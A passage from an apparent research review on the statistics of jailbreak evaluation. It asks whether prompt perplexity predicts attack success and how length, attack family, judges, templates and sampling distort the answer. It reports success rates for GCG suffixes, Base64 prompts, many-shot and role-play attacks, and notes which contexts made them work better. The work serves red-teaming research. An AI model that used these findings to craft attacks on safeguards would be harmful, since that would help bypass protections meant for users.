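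The average success rate for a single response doesn't determine how often an attack succeeds at least once over many responses. Suppose every request has a 1% chance of success per response. Trying each request 90 times would then succeed at least once on about 60% of them. If half the requests have no chance and the other half have a 2% chance, the average is still 1%, but 90 tries succeed on only about 42% of requests.

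Temperature also affects how far a single label can be trusted. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models, using several random seeds at each temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, which Larsen suggests may be because the responses were less coherent. Random label changes tend to make a real correlation between perplexity and attack success look weaker. Running fluent and garbled prompts at different temperatures could also create a false correlation.

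### System prompts and chat templates

Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, measured how much success rates depend on the text around a request. They sent 520 AdvBench requests to seven open models and switched three elements on and off:

- a system prompt, which for most of the models called for caution and harmlessness
- an instruction to begin with an agreeing phrase if the model knew the answer
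- the attack itself

A judge model rated each response from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as a success. Machado and colleagues compared the ratings using the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in another.

With Base64 prompts and the agreeing phrase, removing the system prompt raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 22.11% to 31.15% (p = 0.01) and on Llama 3 from 1.53% to 6.53% (p = 0.0001). On a version of Zephyr trained only on example answers, removing it lowered the rate from 96.15% to 92.88% (p = 0.005). The change was not significant on two other models.

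The agreeing phrase mattered far more. When Machado and colleagues removed it, the success rate of Base64 prompts on this Zephyr model fell from 96.15% to zero, while the rate for an emotional-blackmail prompt in plain English fell only from 85% to 49%. The encoded prompts therefore succeeded more often than the readable one only when the prompts included the phrase. Including or omitting that one line could change whether attack success correlated positively or negatively with perplexity.

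The Mann-Whitney test treats the two groups as independent, although the same 520 requests appeared in both. For a second judge, which gave only yes-or-no labels, Machado and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares the two labels for each request. Under this judge, the system prompt still affected Llama 2, with success rates of 11% and 26%. The small difference on Zephyr disappeared, and its success rate with Base64 fell to 58% with the system prompt and 57% without. For the first judge, the reported rate for Llama 2 with all three elements switched on varies between 22.11% and 24.23% in different tables, so differences of a point or two mean little.

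The chat template also affects the success rate. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B in several reasonable set-ups. The attack succeeded 77% of the time with the template Meta recommends, 85% with the default in Hugging Face's software and 47% with no system message. Omitting the system message went with fewer successes here, whereas removing Machado and colleagues' cautious system prompt led to more on both Llama models.

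Some software errors especially affect optimised suffixes. GCG searches over tokens, but a user can submit only text, and some token sequences can't be produced from any text. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) reports that correcting this and related token-handling errors raised GCG's success rate by up to 28%. Handwritten prompts don't depend on an exact token sequence, so a faulty implementation could lower success mainly among high-perplexity prompts and make fluent ones look more effective by comparison.

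### What to fix in advance

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must measure its own quantity accurately. Comparing the success rate after one try with the rate after 392 tries breaks the first condition, much as comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would. A study of perplexity compares success rates at different perplexities, so both conditions have to hold across the whole range.

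Before collecting responses, researchers should decide whether an attack succeeds when the model doesn't refuse, when it gives an on-topic answer or when it gives useful help. They should also check that the requests are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had treated as prohibited political activity and found that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Answering a harmless question isn't a jailbreak. Such questions may well have low perplexity, so counting the answers as successful attacks could make fluent text look more dangerous than it is.

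Researchers should sample the same number of responses to each prompt, whether it is a plain request or an attack, and use the same temperature, system prompt and template. The main outcome should be the share of responses to each wording that succeed, because each wording has its own perplexity. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen recommends one response at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. The effort spent searching for a prompt is harder to equalise, but researchers can report it separately from the number of responses, as *AdversariaLLM* does.

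People should then label a sample of responses from both ends of the perplexity range without knowing which attack produced them. The sample should include responses that the judge called failures, since otherwise it can't reveal missed successes. These labels give the judge's error rates at each end, and rearranging the earlier formula corrects the observed rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

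*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to use such error rates to correct results and calculate confidence intervals. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this kind of correction requires the error rates to be the same in the labelled sample as in the data being corrected. Labels from fluent prompts alone therefore can't be used to correct results for garbled ones.

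In the invented example, correcting each group with its own error rate gives the true 10% in both. Using the average false positive rate of 16% for both groups gives an impossible −5% for fluent prompts and 25% for garbled ones, so the false gap between them grows from about 25 points to 30.

Even separate corrections need a fair number of human labels. Suppose people check 100 failed attacks that used garbled prompts and find that the judge wrongly marked 30 as successes. The 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate then runs from about 21% to 40%. That uncertainty alone would leave the corrected success rate for garbled prompts anywhere between zero and about 20%.

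## Separating perplexity from prompt length

Long prompts tend to have lower perplexity than short ones, and they may also be better at getting past a model's safety training. If both are true, low-perplexity prompts will succeed more often even if perplexity makes no difference. Prompt length would then be a confounder, because it affects both perplexity and success. The link between length and perplexity was already visible in early work on detecting attacks.

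### Length in an early detection study

Alon and Kamfonas produced their suffix prompts by running GCG on 67 harmful requests, with Vicuna-7B as the target. Their handwritten jailbreaks came from a public collection of prompts said to work on GPT-4. About two-thirds of the ordinary prompts came from Tapir, a dataset of instructions. The rest included reading-comprehension questions, coding requests and messages that people had sent to GPT-4.

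Every suffix prompt had a perplexity above 200, except for the unfinished attacks that ended in exclamation marks. But some ordinary prompts, many of them single words or short phrases, scored ten times higher than the attacks. One-word messages such as "yes" and "thanks" got no perplexity score because their only token had no context.

Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on two features, perplexity and the number of tokens. They measured its performance with the F2 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that the detector flags):

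$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP}$$

TP is the number of attacks caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. A missed attack counts four times as heavily as a false alarm.

| Detector | F2, all test prompts | F2, without handwritten jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
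| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

No single perplexity threshold worked better than one of about 1,000. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test set but none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks. Its scores are consistent with one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts.

Adding length helped because a perplexity that is common for a three-word message is very unusual for a 40-token paragraph. But the classifier also learned the typical length of these attacks, which were short requests with a suffix of GCG's default size. Alon and Kamfonas didn't test length alone, so their results don't show how much perplexity contributed to the classifier's performance.

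### How a long request dilutes a strange suffix

When Alon and Kamfonas plotted perplexity against length on logarithmic scales, the suffix prompts fell along a line, with longer prompts having lower perplexity. A LessWrong post, *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, repeated the analysis with GPT-2. The perplexities it reported for the handwritten jailbreaks differed from the original values by only about 0.2%. It used different suffix prompts, but those of up to 60 tokens formed much the same line. The post attributes the line to how perplexity averages over tokens.

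Suppose a request has $n_r$ tokens and a suffix has $n_s$. The total surprisal of each part is its number of tokens times the logarithm of its perplexity. Adding the two totals, dividing by the number of tokens and taking the exponential gives the perplexity of the whole prompt:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{n_r \log \text{PPL}_r + n_s \log \text{PPL}_s}{n_r + n_s}\right)$$

This is exact if $\text{PPL}_s$ is the suffix's perplexity when it follows that request. Using the formula to predict what happens with a different request requires assuming that the suffix is equally surprising after any request, which the post calls "a big assumption". The assumption would fail for a suffix that repeats words from one request but not from another.

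The table applies the formula to an invented 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 5,000, placed after requests with a perplexity of 30.

| Tokens in the request | Perplexity of the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| 15 | 558 |
| 200 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 33 |

Every row has the same suffix, but the perplexity is about 17 times lower in the last row than in the first. A researcher who saw only these scores might conclude that the last prompt was fluent.

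The post tested the explanation by simulating prompts. Requests averaged 14.5 tokens with a perplexity of about 10, and suffixes averaged 28 tokens with a perplexity of about 25,000. On a plot, the simulated prompts almost covered the real ones. With the average perplexities and suffix length, lengthening the request from 10 to 19 tokens cuts the prompt's perplexity by two-thirds, from about 3,190 to about 1,060.

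The relation isn't exactly a straight line, though it looks like one over a narrow range of lengths. Writing n for the total number of tokens, the formula becomes:

$$\log \text{PPL} = \log \text{PPL}_r + \frac{n_s}{n}\left(\log \text{PPL}_s - \log \text{PPL}_r\right)$$

The suffix's share of the prompt, $n_s/n$, shrinks quickly at first and then slowly as the prompt grows. With the simulation's averages, making a prompt 1% longer lowers its perplexity by about 5% at 43 tokens but only about 0.4% at 500 tokens. The post's own data included suffix prompts of almost 2,000 tokens, and the longer ones followed a shallower line. The post describes them as a second population, but the same formula could produce both slopes. By about 1,000 tokens, prompts with optimised suffixes were hard to distinguish from prompts that ended in exclamation marks.

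### Later tokens are easier to predict

A longer prompt can have lower perplexity even when it contains nothing strange, because the model has more text from which to predict the later tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) compared the average surprisal of the 50th and 500th tokens in many texts. After an early stage of training, the 500th token's surprisal was about 0.4 nats (natural-log units) lower, which corresponds to a perplexity about a third lower. The gap was similar across models of many sizes, except those with only one layer.

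*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that, within contexts of 1,024 tokens, average surprisal falls as a power law in a token's position. *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* (2024) found that a hyperbolic curve fitted better. Both curves fall steeply at first and then flatten, so a 50-token difference in length affects perplexity much more for short prompts than for long ones. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) proposes that the uncertainty in language itself follows a power law in context length and approaches a floor. If so, extra context can lower perplexity only to a limit, even for an ideal model.

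A falling curve could also mean that texts get easier towards the end. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) explains that shifting each text by a random amount rules this out. No position then contains systematically easier material, so a fall in surprisal between the 90th and 100th tokens must come from the added context. In an example from Hugging Face, the text stays the same. A GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 19.44 on a collection of Wikipedia articles when it read them in separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 when it read them in overlapping blocks that gave almost every token at least 512 tokens of context.

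Suppose the first 50 tokens of a text have an average surprisal of 3.8, and the next 450 average 3.4 because the model has more context. A prompt containing only the first 50 tokens has a perplexity of about 45, while one containing all 500 has about 31. In a study comparing them, the perplexities would differ by 14 points, even though both prompts are written in the same style.

How much context helps also depends on the scoring model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares several models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One started with few layers and grew during training by adding copies of them. It predicted early tokens worse than a conventional model of the same final size, matched it around the 1,000th token and predicted later tokens better. Each design had only one training run, so the crossover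 point may not be precise. Still, one scoring model can give short prompts higher perplexity than another model does, and long prompts lower perplexity.

Short prompts also have more variable perplexities, because each score averages over fewer tokens. In the LessWrong post's chart of reading-comprehension prompts, the scores for shorter texts are widely spread, while those for longer texts cluster around 30 to 40. Comparing only the prompts with the highest and lowest perplexities in a sample therefore tends to leave out long prompts.

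### Length and attack success

*Do Anything Now* (2023) found that jailbreaks in circulation averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the length of ordinary prompts, and grew longer from month to month. This suggests that attackers found extra text useful, but they may just have kept adding to old prompts.

Attack families differ even more in length. In *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), one type of attack used prompts of 19 to 38 tokens and another used prompts of 864 to 1,964 tokens. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) reports an average of about 15 tokens for plain requests, 38 for requests translated into Zulu, and 677 for handwritten jailbreaks.

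In the same benchmark, the Zulu prompts succeeded 28% of the time across eight models. An attack called LAA, which starts from a handwritten jailbreak and averages more than 300 tokens, succeeded 85% of the time. But among the three handwritten jailbreaks, the shortest, at 383 tokens, succeeded most often, at 57% against 41% for each of the others. Longer prompts succeeded more often only in the comparison of LAA with the Zulu prompts, and neither comparison isolates the effect of length, because the prompts also differ in content. *Guardians of the Agentic System* (Barua, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports that attack success rose with prompt length, but that raw correlation has the same problem.

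Real conversations show a weaker pattern. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analysed a sample of about 104,000 conversations from a collection of 2.2 million. It counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a classifier rated both the user's and the model's text as toxic, and as a failed one if only the user's text was toxic. The user's messages were somewhat longer in successful jailbreaks than in normal conversations, with a Cliff's delta of 0.20. If ties are ignored, a randomly chosen message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from a normal conversation about 60% of the time. The difference in predictability, measured with the small model Gemma-3-1B, was negligible.

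Successful and failed jailbreaks barely differed in length or predictability. This is some evidence against a strong relation between perplexity and success in everyday use, but success was measured by toxicity, which is a poor measure. A calm, detailed answer to a dangerous question would count as normal, and an offensive joke could count as a successful jailbreak.

The best evidence that length itself matters comes from an experiment in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 harmful requests, each preceded by many example questions and answers, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. To separate length from the number of examples, they filled the same context with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. The attacks' success depended mainly on total length, while the number of examples mostly affected where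 success began to fall.

On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and so did meaningless placeholder text. Repeating a single example worked better than using varied harmful examples. However, these prompts also opened with an instruction to play a secret role. When Kim and colleagues used a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the context was close to its maximum length.

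Attack success didn't rise steadily with prompt length. With role-play instructions, it typically first peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the limit. All the models date from 2024, so newer ones may have different weak points or none at these lengths.

Kim and colleagues didn't measure the perplexity of their prompts, but the repeated examples would probably have scored very low, like the repeated phrases in Wang and colleagues' experiment. If a sample contained many such prompts, their length and repetition could produce a strong link between low perplexity and success.

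### Which false correlation to expect

The direction of the false correlation depends on how length relates to perplexity and to success in the sample.

| Longer prompts have | Longer prompts succeed | False correlation between perplexity and success |
|---|---|---|
| Lower perplexity | More often | Negative: low-perplexity prompts look more effective |
| Lower perplexity | Less often | Positive: high-perplexity prompts look more effective |
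| Higher perplexity | More often | Positive |
| Higher perplexity | Less often | Negative |

The first row is most likely when a sample mixes short, plain requests with long, readable jailbreaks. The second could apply to prompts in the range where Kim and colleagues saw success fall. The third can arise when a study compares plain requests with the same requests plus optimised suffixes, because the suffix makes a prompt both longer and more unusual.

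Suppose a study has 100 short prompts and 100 long ones. Short prompts succeed 10% of the time and long ones 30%, whatever their perplexity. Among the short prompts, 80 have a perplexity of 60 and 20 have a perplexity of 30. Among the long ones, 20 have a perplexity of 60 and 80 have a perplexity of 30. Overall, prompts with a perplexity of 60 succeed 14% of the time, and those with a perplexity of 30 succeed 26% of the time. Perplexity has no effect at either length, but combining the two lengths makes low perplexity appear to almost double the success rate.

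### Ways to control for length

#### Scoring a fixed span

Computing perplexity over the same number of tokens in every prompt prevents dilution. In the earlier example, scoring only the 20-token suffix gives a perplexity of 5,000 in every row. But a suffix after 1,000 tokens has more context than one after 15, which may make it easier to predict. Limiting the scorer to the same number of preceding tokens for every suffix would remove most of that difference.

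For jailbreaks without a suffix, a researcher could score only the first 50 tokens. This would give every prompt the same amount of context, but the score would miss anything unusual that came later, including the harmful request if it was at the end. It would also correct only the perplexity measurement, so length can still create a correlation between perplexity and attack success if longer prompts succeed more often for other reasons.

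#### Matching on length

Matching means comparing only prompts of about the same length, for instance pairs that differ by no more than 10%. It controls for length's effects on both perplexity and success without assuming the shape of either effect. In the example with 200 prompts, comparing prompts within each length gives the correct result that perplexity has no effect on success.

Matching prompts by length may leave many without a match. An attack family with prompts of 19 to 38 tokens can't be matched with one whose prompts have 864 to 1,964. Any result then applies only to lengths that both kinds of prompt share, and a study should report how many prompts it dropped.

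Researchers also have to choose whether to measure length in tokens or bytes. Matching on tokens would pair Zychlinski and Kainan's enciphered passage with an English text more than twice as long. Tokens are the natural choice for studying how much context the target model processes, and bytes for comparing the amount of text.

#### Adjusting for log length

A regression can include length alongside perplexity and estimate how attack success varies with perplexity among prompts of equal length. This keeps more of the data than matching does. Using the logarithm of length makes sense because surprisal changes much more over the first 100 tokens than between tokens 900 and 1,000.

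A straight line in log length may still be too simple. The dilution formula gives a curve, published fits of surprisal by position differ in shape, and success in Kim and colleagues' experiment rose, fell and rose again with length. A spline, which joins short curves smoothly, can follow such patterns. If the adjustment misses part of the effect of length, that part may appear in the regression as an effect of perplexity.

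Adjustment can also hide a lack of overlap. If all the strange prompts are short and all the fluent ones long, the regression will still produce an estimate, but that estimate will depend on assumptions about prompts the sample doesn't contain. Plotting perplexity against length before fitting the regression will reveal this problem. Comparing the regression with one that uses length alone will also show whether perplexity improves predictions of success on held-out prompts.

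#### Adding neutral padding

A researcher could instead add harmless text to the shorter prompts until all have the same length, but Kim and colleagues found that even meaningless text helped some attacks succeed. Padding a plain request to the length of a typical handwritten jailbreak, 555 to 677 tokens, would put it in the range of the early peak in their results.

Padding prompts to the same length also changes their perplexity. Short prompts need more filler than long ones, so the whole-prompt score would partly measure how much filler was added. Padding is more useful for testing the effect of length. A study could add different amounts of several kinds of filler to the same prompts and record how often each version succeeds. The perplexity of the original words, scored without the filler, would stay fixed.

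For a sample of existing jailbreaks, the most dependable option is to match prompts on length where the attack types' length ranges overlap, then adjust for the small differences that remain. If the prompts contain suffixes, researchers should also report the perplexity of the suffix alone.

### When adjustment removes a real effect

Controlling for length is a mistake if the goal is to measure an effect that includes the influence of length. Suppose someone rewrites a blunt 20-token request as a fluent 60-token explanation. Its perplexity falls from 60 to 30, and its success rate rises from 10% to 25%. If adding 40 tokens without improving fluency would have raised the success rate to 20%, then length accounts for 10 of the 15 percentage points. An analysis that adjusts for length would attribute only the other 5 to the rewrite.

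Both figures can be correct. The 15 points measure the total effect of rewriting the request, and the 5 points measure the effect that isn't due to the longer prompt. The smaller figure is the right one for studying whether the target is more likely to comply with predictable wording, and the larger is right for studying whether fluent rewrites are dangerous in practice.

The causal order can also run the other way. Longer prompts might succeed more often because the extra context makes their wording more predictable to the target. Adjusting for length would then discard the differences in perplexity that length had produced, though it wouldn't bias the estimate of perplexity's effect. In a sample like the LessWrong post's simulated attacks, where much of the variation in perplexity comes from length, a study could then have too little variation left to detect a relation between perplexity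 and success.

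## Comparing prompts with the same content and attack type

Prompts of equal length can still differ in what they request and in the type of attack they use. Both differences affect how often a model complies, and attack type is often closely tied to perplexity. Two published comparisons that let attack type vary found opposite relationships between perplexity and compliance.

On Llama 2-7B, Boreiko and colleagues report an 82% success rate for an attack that finds strange strings by random search. PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request in fluent prose, succeeded 4% of the time. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on three models, fluent persuasive paraphrases succeeded 52.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for optimised suffixes. The first result seems to show that high perplexity helps a jailbreak succeed, and the second seems to show the opposite.

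Neither comparison isolates perplexity. The random-search attack places the request and its string inside a fixed template, which PAIR doesn't use, so the template may account for much of the 78-point gap. GCG, which also adds a strange string but uses no such template, succeeded 36% of the time in the same experiment. That rate is closer to the rate for PAIR, the fluent attack (32 points lower), than to the rate for random search (46 points higher).

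In the other study, the persuasion attack changed the argument as well as the style, and it got five responses per request while the suffix attack got one. Most of persuasion's lead over the suffix attack also came from Vicuna. On Llama 2, the model used in both studies, persuasion worked on 11 of 50 requests and suffixes worked on 9.

### How pooling can reverse a result

A study that pools attack families can be wrong about whether vulnerability rises or falls with perplexity, even if it treats every prompt identically. The figures in this table are invented.

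| | Low-perplexity prompts that succeed | High-perplexity prompts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Family B | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Both families | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

High-perplexity prompts succeed more often within each family but much less often when the families are pooled. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. It arises because family A's prompts succeed far more often than family B's and make up most of the low-perplexity prompts. Weighting the two families equally removes this imbalance and gives success rates of 22.5% at low perplexity and 30% at high perplexity.

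The pooled figures describe this collection correctly. A low-perplexity prompt picked from it at random would have a 33% chance of success. But that figure depends on how many prompts of each kind the researcher happened to collect, so we can't tell from it how a model responds to unusual text.

The pooled comparison is misleading even though it is statistically significant. In the pool, the odds of success at high perplexity are 0.45 times those at low perplexity, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.86. Comparing prompts only within families is sound and gives an odds ratio of 1.6, with an interval of about 0.7 to 3.9. This result isn't significant because each family has only 20 prompts in one of its two groups.

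Differences between requests can produce the same reversal. If a model readily answers mild requests, and the mild requests in a sample happen to have low perplexity, fluent wording will seem to make the model more likely to answer even when wording has no effect.

### An audit of fluent jailbreaks

A study can avoid such reversals by testing only one broad kind of jailbreak, but its prompts may then vary too little in perplexity to show much about its effect. The audit by Pratap and colleagues has this limitation. Its 100 jailbreaks were all fluent, and they included personas, hypothetical scenarios and paraphrases. The researchers took them from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. They used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to label the responses of six open-weight models, and three people checked a subset of the labels.

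Perplexity can be correlated with attack success only for Phi-4 and Granite 4.1, because the other four models refused every prompt when undefended.

The perplexity detector that Pratap and colleagues used, which flagged none of 3,000 records, also differed from Alon and Kamfonas's, which scored whole prompts. Pratap and colleagues describe theirs as a "token-ratio detector", with a ten-token window and thresholds from 2 to 10. They also write that a token-ratio heuristic filtered 803 records although none had crossed the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with a detector that flagged nothing. The paper gives no perplexity values for the prompts, so readers can't check whether the more predictable ones succeeded more often.

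The audit's most relevant test for perplexity is of SmoothLLM, a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote over the responses. Pratap and colleagues used ten copies and changed characters at a rate of 10%. These changes kept the request and the type of attack the same but almost certainly raised the text's perplexity, though the researchers didn't measure it.

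Attack success rose from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 (p ≈ 0.03) and fell from 56% to 49% on Granite (p ≈ 0.32). Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise disrupts the surface text that a model learned to refuse, and that this has the most effect on a model already close to complying. Their explanation fits the idea that safety training doesn't cover strange text, but it doesn't account for the drop on Granite, which may be due to chance.

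The other defences that the audit tested on these prompts help to put the Phi-4 result in context.

| What the defence did | Success on Phi-4 | Success on Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% | 56% |
| Random character noise | 38% | 49% |
| Fluent rewrites with the same meaning | 32% | 62.5% |
| Hid 30% of tokens and had the model fill them in | 36% | 28% |
| Perplexity detector that flagged nothing | 11% | 52% |

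Fluent rewriting and filling in hidden words also raised success on Phi-4, although neither should make a prompt much stranger. In the last row, Phi-4's success rate fell by 13 points, almost as much as it rose under character noise, even though a detector that flags nothing shouldn't change the rate. The puzzling heuristic could explain the fall if it blocked some prompts, but it wouldn't explain why Gemma 4's rate rose from 0% to 5% in the same condition. Random differences between runs probably caused at least some of these changes.

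The p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence for other reasons too. It comes from one of 30 comparisons between a defence and a baseline, and Pratap and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. Their test treated the two sets of results as independent, although the same 100 prompts produced both. The noisy condition combined ten responses by vote, while the baseline used one. The result is a reason to run a controlled experiment on character noise, with repeated responses to each version of a prompt.

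### Do predictors carry over to new attack methods?

A relation between perplexity and success might hold within one attack family but not in another. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) tested whether prompt features in general predict success across attack types. Its dataset contains 300 harmful requests, each in its original form and in 35 attack formats, for a total of 10,800 prompts. Because every request appears in every format, the design separates the effect of the request from the effect of the attack.

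They sent the prompts to five open-weight models and labelled the responses with an automatic judge. They then trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the jailbreak will succeed. The training data had equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right half the time. The probes were between 70% and 89% accurate on new examples of attack methods in their training data.

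To test transfer, Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the methods left out ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe. It was highest on Ministral-8B, which they describe as lacking safety fine-tuning. On the other four models, no type of probe averaged more than 64%.

One explanation is that a probe partly learns to recognise attack methods and how often each one works, which helps only when the test prompts use the same methods. But the features also affected whether the models complied. When Kirch and colleagues altered the models' internal states in the direction that one type of probe linked with successful attacks, average compliance with 100 plain harmful requests rose from 21% to 41%. Altering them in the opposite direction reduced it to 4.8%.

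The accuracy on unseen methods is hard to interpret exactly because the held-out sets seem to have included all 300 prompts for a method instead of equal numbers of successes and failures. A probe trained on balanced data could then score below 50% by predicting too many successes for a method that rarely works. Kirch and colleagues also note that there might be universal features their probes couldn't detect.

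They didn't measure perplexity, so the experiment doesn't show whether perplexity would transfer. It might even transfer better than a probe, because a single number has less room to fit the quirks of the training attacks. But a probe uses far more information about a prompt, and it still often failed on unfamiliar methods. A slope estimated from role-play prompts therefore may not apply to translations or suffixes. A study can check this by leaving out one attack family at a time, fitting the relation on the rest, and predicting attack success in the family it left out.

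### Comparing two wordings of one request

The most direct way to hold content and attack type constant is to compare two wordings of the same request within one attack family. For example, a study might have 200 pairs of role-play prompts, each with a more predictable and a less predictable version. In 150 pairs, both versions succeed or both fail, so those pairs don't favour either version. Of the other 50 pairs, only the more predictable version succeeds in 32, and only the less predictable version succeeds in 18.

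The odds ratio is 32/18, or about 1.8 in favour of the more predictable wording. An exact test on the 50 informative pairs gives a p-value of about 0.065. Even 200 pairs may therefore be too few when most requests always fail or always succeed. Choosing requests that the target answers some of the time gives more informative pairs, but the result then applies to borderline requests.

Two wordings can also differ in more than perplexity. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, a study of jailbreaks that combine text with an image. They kept the harmful instruction byte-identical and measured several properties of the images before testing any model. They attributed an effect to one property only if no other measured property changed.

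Five of their tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing, but only one also met this rule. On Qwen3-VL-8B, reassigning the images so that they no longer related to the request lowered the success rate by about 12 points. Applying the rule also showed that two of their earlier tests were flawed, because changing the number of tiles in an image had also changed how visible the harmful content was. On another model, a difference in padding and borders, which wasn't among the properties under study, was associated with a 19-point gap.

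A perplexity study could apply the same rule to length, language, punctuation and the presence of a persona. If the less predictable prompt also leaves out a persuasive argument, the pair measures the effect of both changes together. Even a pair that passes the check might differ in something nobody measured, as the padding example shows.

### A regression for mixed collections

Most existing collections don't contain neat pairs. A logistic regression can still compare like with like by giving each request, attack family and target model its own baseline:

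$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(\text{PPL}) + \beta_2 \log(\text{length}) + \text{request} + \text{family} + \text{target}$$

Here p is the probability that a response counts as a success, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds. The terms on the right do different jobs:

- **Log perplexity** is the predictor of interest. If β₁ is 0.3, doubling the perplexity multiplies the odds of success by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. A prompt with a 20% chance of success would then have a chance of about 23.5%.
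- **Log length** allows for the length effects described earlier.
- **Request** gives each harmful goal its own baseline, so that an easy request doesn't make its usual wording look effective.
- **Family** does the same for each type of attack. In the invented example above, including it changes the estimated odds ratio for high perplexity from 0.45 to 1.6.
- **Target** allows for some models complying more than others. It matters most when models receive different prompts, as they do when an attacker searches for a separate suffix for each one.

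Using these terms means assuming that a family is equally strong on every target, apart from the target's own baseline. Kirch and colleagues' results make this doubtful, since four different methods ranked first across their five models. Adding a separate baseline for each combination of family and target removes the assumption but requires more data. The slope for perplexity may also differ between families, which can be tested by adding a term for perplexity multiplied by family. If the slopes differ, a single average slope can hide opposite effects.

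Researchers already use regressions of this kind to study jailbreaks. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had 26 people write 726 prompts, sent each prompt to four models, and estimated how attack success depended on the target model and on whether the prompt included an image. Their regression had a separate baseline for each prompt and each person who rated the responses. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) also let the effect of language vary with the attack strategy and the category of harm. Neither regression included perplexity, but it would be simple to add.

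Both studies treated the prompt baselines as random effects, meaning they assumed that the baselines come from a common distribution. This lets a model estimate many baselines from few observations each. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use such models to estimate how difficult each test question is and where the variation in results comes from.

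However, random effects are risky for attack families because, in their basic form, they assume that a family's baseline is unrelated to its average perplexity. Simpson's paradox arises from such a link. With only a few families, estimating each baseline separately (a fixed effect) is safer. Another option is to include each family's average log perplexity as a separate term, so that differences between families can't affect the estimate within families.

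### When perplexity and attack family barely overlap

Regression can't separate the effect of perplexity from that of attack family if a prompt's family almost determines its perplexity. Once each family has its own baseline, only differences in perplexity within families can inform β₁. A family whose prompts all have the same perplexity adds nothing to the estimate, and if every family is like this, β₁ can't be estimated at any sample size.

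Usually there is some variation within families, but not much. The resulting loss of precision is easy to calculate for an ordinary linear regression, and logistic regression behaves similarly. The standard error of the perplexity slope grows by this factor:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-R^2}}$$

R² is the share of the variation in log perplexity that the other terms explain.

In a hypothetical dataset, half the prompts are role-play prompts with a typical perplexity of 30, and half are suffix prompts with a typical perplexity of 3,000. Within each family, log perplexity has a standard deviation of 0.3, so most role-play prompts lie between about 20 and 45. Family then explains 98.3% of the variation in log perplexity, and the standard error is almost eight times what it would be if perplexity and family were unrelated. Offsetting that increase would take about 60 times as many prompts.

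The range of perplexities within each attack type also limits what the data can show. In this example, they can show whether a role-play prompt with a perplexity of 40 succeeds more often than one at 20, or a suffix prompt at 4,000 more often than one at 2,000. They can't show whether raising a role-play prompt's perplexity from 30 to 3,000 would change how often it succeeds. A fitted line would hide that gap, as it can with length.

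Plotting log perplexity for each family before running any regression shows whether the families overlap. Where they do, the analysis can use prompts from the shared range. Where they don't, a wide confidence interval for β₁ is inconclusive, and authors shouldn't report it as evidence that perplexity has no effect. Collecting more of the same attacks helps little, because the comparison requires both fluent and strange versions within the same family.

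### Prompts that share a template

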